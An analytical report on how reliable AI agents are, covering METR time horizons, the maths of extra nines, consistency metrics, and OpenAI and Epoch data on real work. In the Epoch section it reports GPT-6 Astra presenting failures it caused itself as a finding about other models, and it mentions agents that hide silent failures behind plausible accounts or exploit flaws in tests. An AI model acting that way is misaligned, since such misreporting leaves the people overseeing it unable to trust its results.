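These arguments lead to different predictions about how much work each additional nine of reliability takes. If a system has to meet rare situations one at a time, each nine takes more work than the last. Karpathy expects the work per nine to stay constant. If every improvement also makes the system better at handling the unfamiliar, the work per nine could fall. Even modest differences in these predictions greatly affect estimates of how far a 90% reliable agent has come.

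| If the cost of each nine | Work for the first four nines | Share of the work done at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 7% |
| Stays constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
| Halves | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | 53% |

Each nine of reliability can take the same amount of effort for several reasons. If m situations are all equally common, each nine takes about 2.3 × m trials in Hutter's model. The effort per nine is also constant if each round of engineering removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, whatever they are. If each round halves them, for example, each nine takes a little over three rounds.

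Reliability can also improve by nines at a steady pace when each nine takes far more experience than the last, as long as experience grows fast enough. Waymo's driverless miles rose from one million in 2023 to 271 million by June 2026. If a were 2 for driving, and engineers fixed every problem the cars encountered, that growth would have cut failures about 16-fold, or 1.2 nines in roughly three years, which is close to the pace Karpathy remembers at Tesla. But another 1.2 nines would require about 73 billion miles. At its 2026 rate of four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 350 years to drive that far. To maintain the pace, its fleet would have to keep growing exponentially, or Waymo would have to learn more from each mile.

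Software agents can gather experience much faster than cars, but experience leads to a fix only when somebody notices the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined 22 incidents in which a working agent system failed silently, sometimes producing a plausible account instead of an error message. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People looking at the output discovered about 70% of them, and the system's unit tests caught almost none.

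To find out whether each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes more effort than the last, less, or the same, a developer would have to record the failure rate on one kind of work against the total effort spent on improving it. The work has to stay the same throughout, because adding harder tasks can obscure real progress, and dropping them can make an agent look more reliable when it hasn't improved. On a chart where each nine has the same height, the line is straight if every nine takes the same effort, flattens if later nines take more, and steepens if they take less. The last part of the line is the hardest to draw because an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts provides very few failures to count.

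Even a clear trend line wouldn't show what caused it. Novikov shows that different mechanisms can produce learning curves of the same shape, so a forecaster can't safely assume that a past trend will continue. A more direct test would be to improve an agent using some kinds of failure while keeping others out of its training and hidden from its engineers. If the hidden kinds become rarer about as fast as the others, the agent is generalizing, and each later nine of reliability may take less work. If they stay as common as before, the engineers are only fixing known kinds of failure one by one.

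In a bounded job, the list of situations may be short enough for a system to meet them all. In Hutter's model, each further gain in reliability takes more experience than the last until only a few situations remain, and then each gain takes the same amount. Open-ended work has no limit on new situations, so full autonomy there depends much more on how well agents handle tasks unlike any they have met.

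## How much does "usually works" overstate what an agent can do alone?

An agent that finishes week-long tasks half the time may be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Both lengths are how long the tasks take a skilled human, and the 12-minute figure comes from extending a curve well past the data behind it. On the same curve, if progress kept up its recent pace, agents would finish week-long tasks 99% of the time only about 28 months after they first finished them half the time.

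### METR's curve

These figures build on METR's time horizons, which compare AI agents with professionals on the same software tasks. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience. Each task has clear instructions and a test of success that a computer can score. METR runs each agent on each task six times. If an agent may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, several reviewers check the run and can change its score.

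For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and log₂(t) goes up by one whenever that time doubles. A better agent has a higher α, which raises its chance of success at every task length. The slope β measures how much each doubling in length lowers the odds of success. If β is 0.6, each doubling multiplies those odds by about 0.55. An agent with a 50% chance on one task would then have a 35% chance on a typical task twice as long and a 65% chance on a typical task half as long.

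The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that neither is how long an agent can work unattended. A horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

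### The latest horizons

By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best agents couldn't do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called its task set nearly saturated, meaning the tasks could hardly distinguish a very good agent from an even better one. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The longest tasks also had the weakest human timings. After METR (2026) enlarged the set that January, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had usable human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The resulting horizons are very uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours has a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

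On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that AI did worse where the work called for judgment. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also says the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

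ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's time horizon estimates depend on the human timings. METR treats its average human times as exact, although they come from only a few people and leave out failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the estimates, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because a person giving up after ten hours suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate.

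A larger error is possible if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If they were off by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount scales every agent's horizon equally, so it doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the short ones and could change the doubling time.

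The choice of tasks matters more for the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Errors in the horizons matter less for forecasting dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the reported pace. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 spans almost a factor of four, which is still only about seven months of progress.

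### From 50% to 99%

METR's formula gives the horizon at any success rate. At a success rate q, the log-odds are ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), so the horizon H(q) has to satisfy:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α − β × log₂ H(q)

At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ H(50%) equals α ÷ β. Solving for H(q) and substituting this value gives:

H(q) = H(50%) × 2^(−ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and β is 0.6. Both values are illustrative.

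| Success rate | Task length | Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | None |
| 80% | 8 hours | 2.3 | 8 months |
| 90% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 3.7 | 13 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 7.7 | 28 months |
| 99.9% | 49 seconds | 11.5 | 41 months |

A company that will accept one failure in five can give this agent a day's work. If it will accept only one failure in a hundred, it has to split the work into pieces of about 12 minutes, 1/200 of the headline figure.

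But a factor of 200 is only 7.7 doublings. If all the horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach 40 hours in about 28 months. Each further nine will then take another 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months. That is faster than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy remembered from Tesla. The constant time per nine fits his claim that each nine takes about as much work as the last, provided the work proceeds at a steady speed.

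The assumed slope also affects the wait much less than it affects the task length. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.8 lengthens the 99% horizon more than fiftyfold, from 50 seconds to 45 minutes, but only about halves the wait, from 41 months to 21. A slower trend would change the wait by about as much. The wait for 99% would be 33 months if the horizon doubled every 131 days, METR's January estimate for the years since 2023, and just over four years if it doubled every 196 days, as METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

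This affects anyone estimating when agents reach a given level on an autonomy ladder. PYMNTS described OpenAI's Level 3 as AI that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. A forecaster could say agents reached that level when they began to succeed half the time on work of that length, or when they began to succeed 99 times in 100. On these assumptions, the two dates would be more than two years apart. A forecaster who chose the earlier date and expected companies to withdraw their supervisors at that point would be too optimistic by at least that much.

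The calculation assumes that the slope β stays the same as agents improve, so that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. Some evidence supports this. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher success rates. Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's original curves, which give each AI its own slope, with a version in which all the AIs share one. The shared-slope version predicted results on new tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. It should have done worse if newer agents had much flatter or steeper curves than older ones.

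### When every step has to go right

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. The 50% horizon then acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ H(50%))

With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the agent has a 25% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a 120-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 13 hours, compared with 8 hours on the logistic curve, and its 99% horizon is 35 minutes, compared with 12 minutes. The wait for a 99% horizon of 40 hours is 22 months, compared with 28 months on the logistic curve.

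In this model, small risks compound. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish the whole task 90% of the time, it needs a per-step success rate of 99.9%, and to finish it 99% of the time, it needs 99.99%.

Compounding also magnifies improvements. An agent that halves its error rate per step can do tasks with twice as many steps at the same overall success rate. That could help explain why horizons grow so quickly while performance on each step seems to improve only a little.

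Most mistakes aren't fatal if the agent notices them. A programmer who mistypes a variable name gets an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to catch and repair mistakes at that rate would help this agent as much as raising its reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9%.

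The two models' predictions differ most for very long tasks. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the logistic curve predicts a 12% success rate, while the constant-risk model predicts only 0.1%. METR's results for GPT-5 also count against the simplest version of the constant-risk model, in which all tasks of the same length are equally hard. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

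If each of those tasks had been a coin flip, all six runs would have succeeded or all six would have failed on only about 3% of them, rather than the observed two-thirds. So tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and "50%" is largely an average of tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. Ord's model may still describe what happens within a single task, with a different risk of failure per hour for each task.

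Risks also add up across separate tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. But an unsupervised agent might well have to work through such a list. At 99% success per problem, it would get about ten wrong. That may be tolerable if the problems are separate customer complaints. But if each answer feeds into the next, one wrong answer can spoil everything that follows, and the chance of getting all thousand right is about 0.004%.

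### The missing 99% measurements

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them. Those tasks would have to be very short, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If a scoring mistake made one task in fifty impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

The 12-minute figure therefore depends on the shape of the curve in a region with little data. It also falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were almost no harder for AI. If an agent's success rate barely changes across that range, a tiny error in measuring it could move the 99% horizon from one end to the other.

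A logistic curve also forces the success rate towards 100% as tasks get shorter, and real agents might not behave that way. Suppose the agent in the example also fails 2% of all tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction or losing its connection to a tool. Its 50% horizon would drop only from 40 hours to 38, and its 80% horizon from 8 hours to 7. But it would have no 99% horizon, because it would fail at least 2% of the time even on tasks that take a few seconds.

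In that case, the usual charts could mislead forecasters for years. The 50% and 80% horizons could keep doubling every few months while the 2% failure rate stayed the same, and the 28-month estimate would be useless. If developers then fixed the faulty tool connection, the 99% horizon could immediately jump from zero to several minutes. To find out whether agents have such a floor, METR or someone else would have to run them thousands of times on easy tasks.

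METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, so its horizons overstate what agents can do unsupervised at any success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the 80% horizons people extrapolate from METR's data are many times longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

### Succeeding every time

A success rate is usually an average over many tasks, and agents with the same average can differ greatly in how dependable they are. Researchers use two measures to bring this out. The first, written pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k tries. The second, pass^k, is the share that it completes on all k tries. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and with independent tries:

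pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is closer to measuring an agent's capability, while pass^k is closer to measuring its reliability. The table compares three hypothetical agents that each succeed on 80% of single tries.

| The agent's success rate on each task | One try | All of five tries | At least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 33% | More than 99.9% |
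| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the others | 80% | 54% | More than 99% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which of these agents is better depends on the job. If an agent can check its work and try again, the one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task will eventually finish nearly all of them. If the first attempt counts, as when an agent sends payments, its owner would do better with the one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks. The owner could give it those tasks unsupervised and keep the rest for people, but only if the owner knows beforehand which tasks it can do.

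GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of about two hours look more like a mix of the second and third agents. Its average success rate near 50% suggests that nobody could leave it alone, but it succeeded on every run of about a third of the tasks. An average can therefore understate what an agent can do alone in a few well-chosen jobs while overstating what it can do alone across all of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model can't score well by getting one version right and a nearly identical one wrong.

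The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several chances at each family of questions, they all scored 100%, so they could answer every type. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Their average failure rate rose from about 3% to about 14%, even though the questions were no harder.

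These failure rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five existing models had got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the errors also involved vision, which matters little for an agent that edits spreadsheets. But the test is lenient in that each question needs only one answer. An agent may make dozens of such judgments in one task, and a single wrong one can make the whole task fail.

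Models with nearly the same capability can also differ widely in reliability. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all could answer at least 98.5% of the families given several chances, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Buyers can therefore get much more consistency on easy questions by choosing a better model.

### Are newer agents more reliable?

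*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved noticeably but overall reliability improved only a little. Models from different companies had similar scores, which suggests that the problem doesn't come from one developer's methods.

They took their definition of reliability from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four parts with twelve measures in all.

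**Consistency** means that the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. **Robustness** means that it still succeeds when a tool fails, when a database returns its columns in a different order, or when the user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". **Predictability** means that its stated confidence matches its results. **Safety** depends on how often it breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm follows.

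The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide the worst cases. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

Their central design choice was to measure reliability separately from accuracy. For each task, the consistency of results is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that succeeds on 20% of runs gets 0.36, and so does one that succeeds on 80%. The robustness scores work similarly, because they divide the agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its accuracy under normal ones. If tool failures cut one agent's success rate from 50% to 45% and another's from 90% to 81%, both score 0.9.

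This separation is useful for research, since otherwise any gain in accuracy would look like a gain in reliability. But it means that a small gain in the overall score may not be a small gain for users. Of the two agents with a robustness score of 0.9, one fails 55% of the time when tools break down and the other fails 19% of the time, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company. The overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps each time. An auditor might value that, but a customer who wants a bug fixed probably wouldn't mind if the agent fixed it differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave this part out for creative work.

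The study first appeared in February 2026, so it is not direct evidence about the models released that autumn. But its results conflict with the most optimistic reading of METR's trend, in which reliability follows capability after a fixed delay. On METR's curve, an agent that gets better at long tasks must also get more dependable at short ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could become more accurate on a set of tasks without becoming much more consistent, much less sensitive to small changes, or much better at judging their own chances of success.

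They single out consistency and predictability as the two parts that need urgent work. Predictability matters especially for removing supervision, because an agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can ask for help only then. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of its tasks. If it passes a person the 15% where its confidence is lowest, and those include nine-tenths of its failures, it will fail on only about 1.2% of the tasks it keeps. That adds almost a full nine of reliability without making the agent any better at the work. If its confidence is unrelated to its results, it will still fail on 10% of the tasks it keeps after handing over the same number.

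## How do agents perform on real work?

AI agents do much worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. The writer Ramez Naam calculates that benchmarks overstate the length of task that agents can do dependably by a factor of 33 to 41. Differences in measurement could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

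### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each delegated task would take a person and how often agents completed such tasks without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two task lengths.

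| Time a person would need | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For a similar analysis in September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. Such choices can make the figures too high or too low. If a researcher quietly gives up on a task, the outcome may be unclear, and leaving out such cases makes agents look better. But researchers also step in to save time or because they changed their minds, so an intervention doesn't mean that the agent would have failed.

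Agents succeed much more often with help. In its September analysis, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unassisted 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This gap is probably partly due to how easily the work can be checked, though the tasks may also have differed in length. An engineer can quickly confirm a fault in a training run once an agent points it out, but serving code has to be checked for speed and for how well it fits into a large existing system.

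In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unassisted. This is consistent with the announcement because the definition includes human direction, but a forecaster who took it to mean that agents could work alone for days would have greatly overestimated them.

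Agents that fail this often can still be very valuable. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in interviews, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

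### Work that people grade

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could do its staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a set of tasks the group does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the agents' results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and counted a task as ready to automate only if the agent met all of them. The two highest scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

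The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work involving judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text they process), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

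Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Graders scored the work by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work wouldn't have caught many of these problems.

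An agent can score 82% even if Epoch could use far less than 82% of its work as it stood. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 82%, the agent will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% it will do so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. An agent could therefore improve for a long time while producing almost no acceptable work, then produce acceptable work on most tasks after gaining a few more points. The fact that none met the standard is weak evidence that the standard is far away.

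METR has also begun testing judgment. In one of its new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The test is demanding because the staff design evaluations for a living and might also reject many proposals from people. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but training is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

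Even in programming, passing an automatic check isn't always enough. In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software and automated tests score the fixes. METR concluded that the people who maintain the software would not accept many of the fixes that passed. Maintainers also have to consider whether other programmers can understand a change and whether it will make later work harder, which the tests may not cover.

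### Naam's comparison

Naam tried to quantify the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR can no longer measure the strongest agents well, so some forecasters estimate those agents' time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam compared these estimates with how OpenAI's and Google's agents performed on real work inside each company. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results.

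Naam also compared both companies' results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that, with 80% success, agents could do tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they are matched by model, while these larger ratios compare each company's agents with the best in the field. Naam found even larger gaps for the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast AI progress, which overestimated the horizons more than a hundredfold.

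OpenAI's published success rates support the 12-minute figure, though it sounds implausibly short for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the next band is about 5.7 hours. METR's logistic curve, drawn through success rates of 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

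The 80% horizon is so short because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers these agents' success rate by only 11 percentage points, so raising it from 46% to 80% requires much shorter tasks. One would expect such a slow decline if length were only a small part of what makes real work hard. An agent can complete a routine six-hour request but fail a ten-minute one because the researcher left out a crucial fact.

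Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks a computer can score, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier work of real jobs. The results from Epoch and METR fit that explanation, but they don't establish a factor of 33, and several other things could produce part of the gap.

### How much could measurement explain?

Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, such as an experiment that needs unavailable data or a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. If a fifth of OpenAI's requests were impossible, agents would be completing about 58% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. On the same curve, their 80% horizon for possible tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

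A fifth is a high guess for the share of impossible tasks in some kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of run-monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those can have been impossible, and only if every failure was on an impossible task. An unsupervised agent also has to recognize an impossible request and explain the problem. If it spends six hours producing a plausible but useless result instead, its employer has good reason to count that as a failure.

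The two measures of human time may not match either. METR's benchmark times come from people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an insider, and insiders work three times as fast as newcomers, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would be a 36-minute task on METR's scale. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 11-fold, and adding the guess about impossible tasks would reduce it to about fourfold. Both adjustments are illustrative but plausible, so 33 is a poor estimate of how much less capable agents are on real work.

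The index relates benchmarks as a whole to METR's software tasks only imperfectly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and only 164 in software engineering. Converting the overall score into a software horizon therefore overstates Astra's horizon. Lewis's doubts about whether benchmark scores measure distance apply here too.

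This error would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Astra's overall and software scores differ by two points, half the difference between Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162. It would be surprising if half the difference between two models from the same company represented 18 months of progress.

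Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's agents with estimates for those companies' own models, but it could mean that the gap is smaller at Anthropic. Epoch's test offers some support for this, since Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on real tasks although the two models roughly tie on the index. But Fable 5.2 didn't meet the employee standard either.

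Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude could have done the work alone. It is also based partly on Claude's own ratings.

Outsiders have little other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that OpenAI's data should count against the larger claims about Anthropic. This inference is reasonable, but Epoch's results suggest that models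 with similar benchmark scores can still differ a good deal in how well they do real work.

### How harder requests hide progress

People give agents the work they think an agent can do, not a random sample of their work, and their choices change as the agents improve. This affects any comparison over time, and it could make OpenAI's figures overstate or understate how well agents perform.

Suppose all delegated tasks that take two to four hours are either routine or hard. The table shows how the same starting point could lead to two misleading results.

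| | Share of requests that are routine | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Same agent, easier requests | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Better agent, harder requests | 10% | 70% | 20% | 25% |

In the middle row, the success rate doubles because people have learned what to delegate, although the agent is no better. In the last row, the agent has improved by ten percentage points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate is unchanged because people have responded by giving it harder work. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, doesn't separate these two effects, because all the tasks in the table are equally long.

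OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may have affected its figures. The only direct evidence of how delegation changed comes from its September report, which found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. If requests also became harder within each length band, agents improved by more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests. However, researchers probably also learned which tasks to avoid giving agents, which would make the rise overstate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by running each new agent on the same fixed set of old requests.

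METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, changes in delegation can't explain the improvement. But the pilot covered one task and measured people working with an AI, so Fable 5 may have been a better assistant without being much more able to work alone.

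Selection affects Epoch's test too. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that work. If a test keeps only the tasks that agents fail, agents will keep failing it even as they master more tasks. The same effect occurs in OpenAI's figures when researchers turn a solved problem into a routine script, because they no longer delegate that problem.

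Selection also hides work that agents can't do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September report, so the success rates mostly cover work that researchers already thought worth delegating. An agent running a whole research project alone would also have to do the parts that people currently keep for themselves.

### Is the gap closing or widening?

Agents are getting better at real work, but the gap between their time horizons on real work and on benchmarks seems to be widening at 80% success. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or AI 2027 predicted. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October gives a similar result and also shows faster growth at 50%.

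| Horizon on delegated work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.9-fold in those seven months. The 50% horizon on real work grew more slowly, doubling about every five months, which is close to the 131 days METR estimated in January for its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely grew, and rounding in the published percentages could account for all of its growth. Estimating it also requires extrapolating the curve well below the two-hour tasks it is based on.

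Many forecasts assume that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon, and this pattern, if real, undermines that assumption. The slope β in METR's formula fell from about 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October. The agents improved most on long tasks, which they had almost always failed. Their reliability on short tasks, which researchers need before they can stop checking the work, improved much less. Researchers may also have begun sending agents messier short requests, which would flatten the curve in the same way.

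To close the 33-fold gap with today's benchmark-based estimate, the 80% horizon on real work has to double about five times. That would take 18 months at the reported benchmark pace, about two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50% horizon, and about eight years at the pace of its 80% horizon. All the real-work figures come from four rounded percentages at one company, so the eight-year figure is more a reason not to use the benchmark pace than a forecast.

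Much of the gap comes from the help that a benchmark's designers give an agent before it starts. They make sure that the task is possible, write down everything the agent needs to know and supply a test of success. In a job, a person usually has to do that work today. A company can narrow the gap without a better model by writing clearer requests and building automatic checks, as programmers often do already. For open-ended work, the agent would have to find out what its employer wants and judge whether it has succeeded, and Epoch and METR found agents weakest at those skills.

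## What must be shown before the supervisor can be removed?

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often the agent fails on its own and how much harm those failures do. Records of supervised work are a poor guide because they show the combined results of the agent and its supervisor. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing a lower failure rate can take far more.

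### What a supervisor adds

Supervisors choose tasks that suit the agent, clarify what they want, catch errors and take responsibility for the result. An outsider who looks only at the finished work will credit the agent with most of what the supervisor did.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions led by novices in the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

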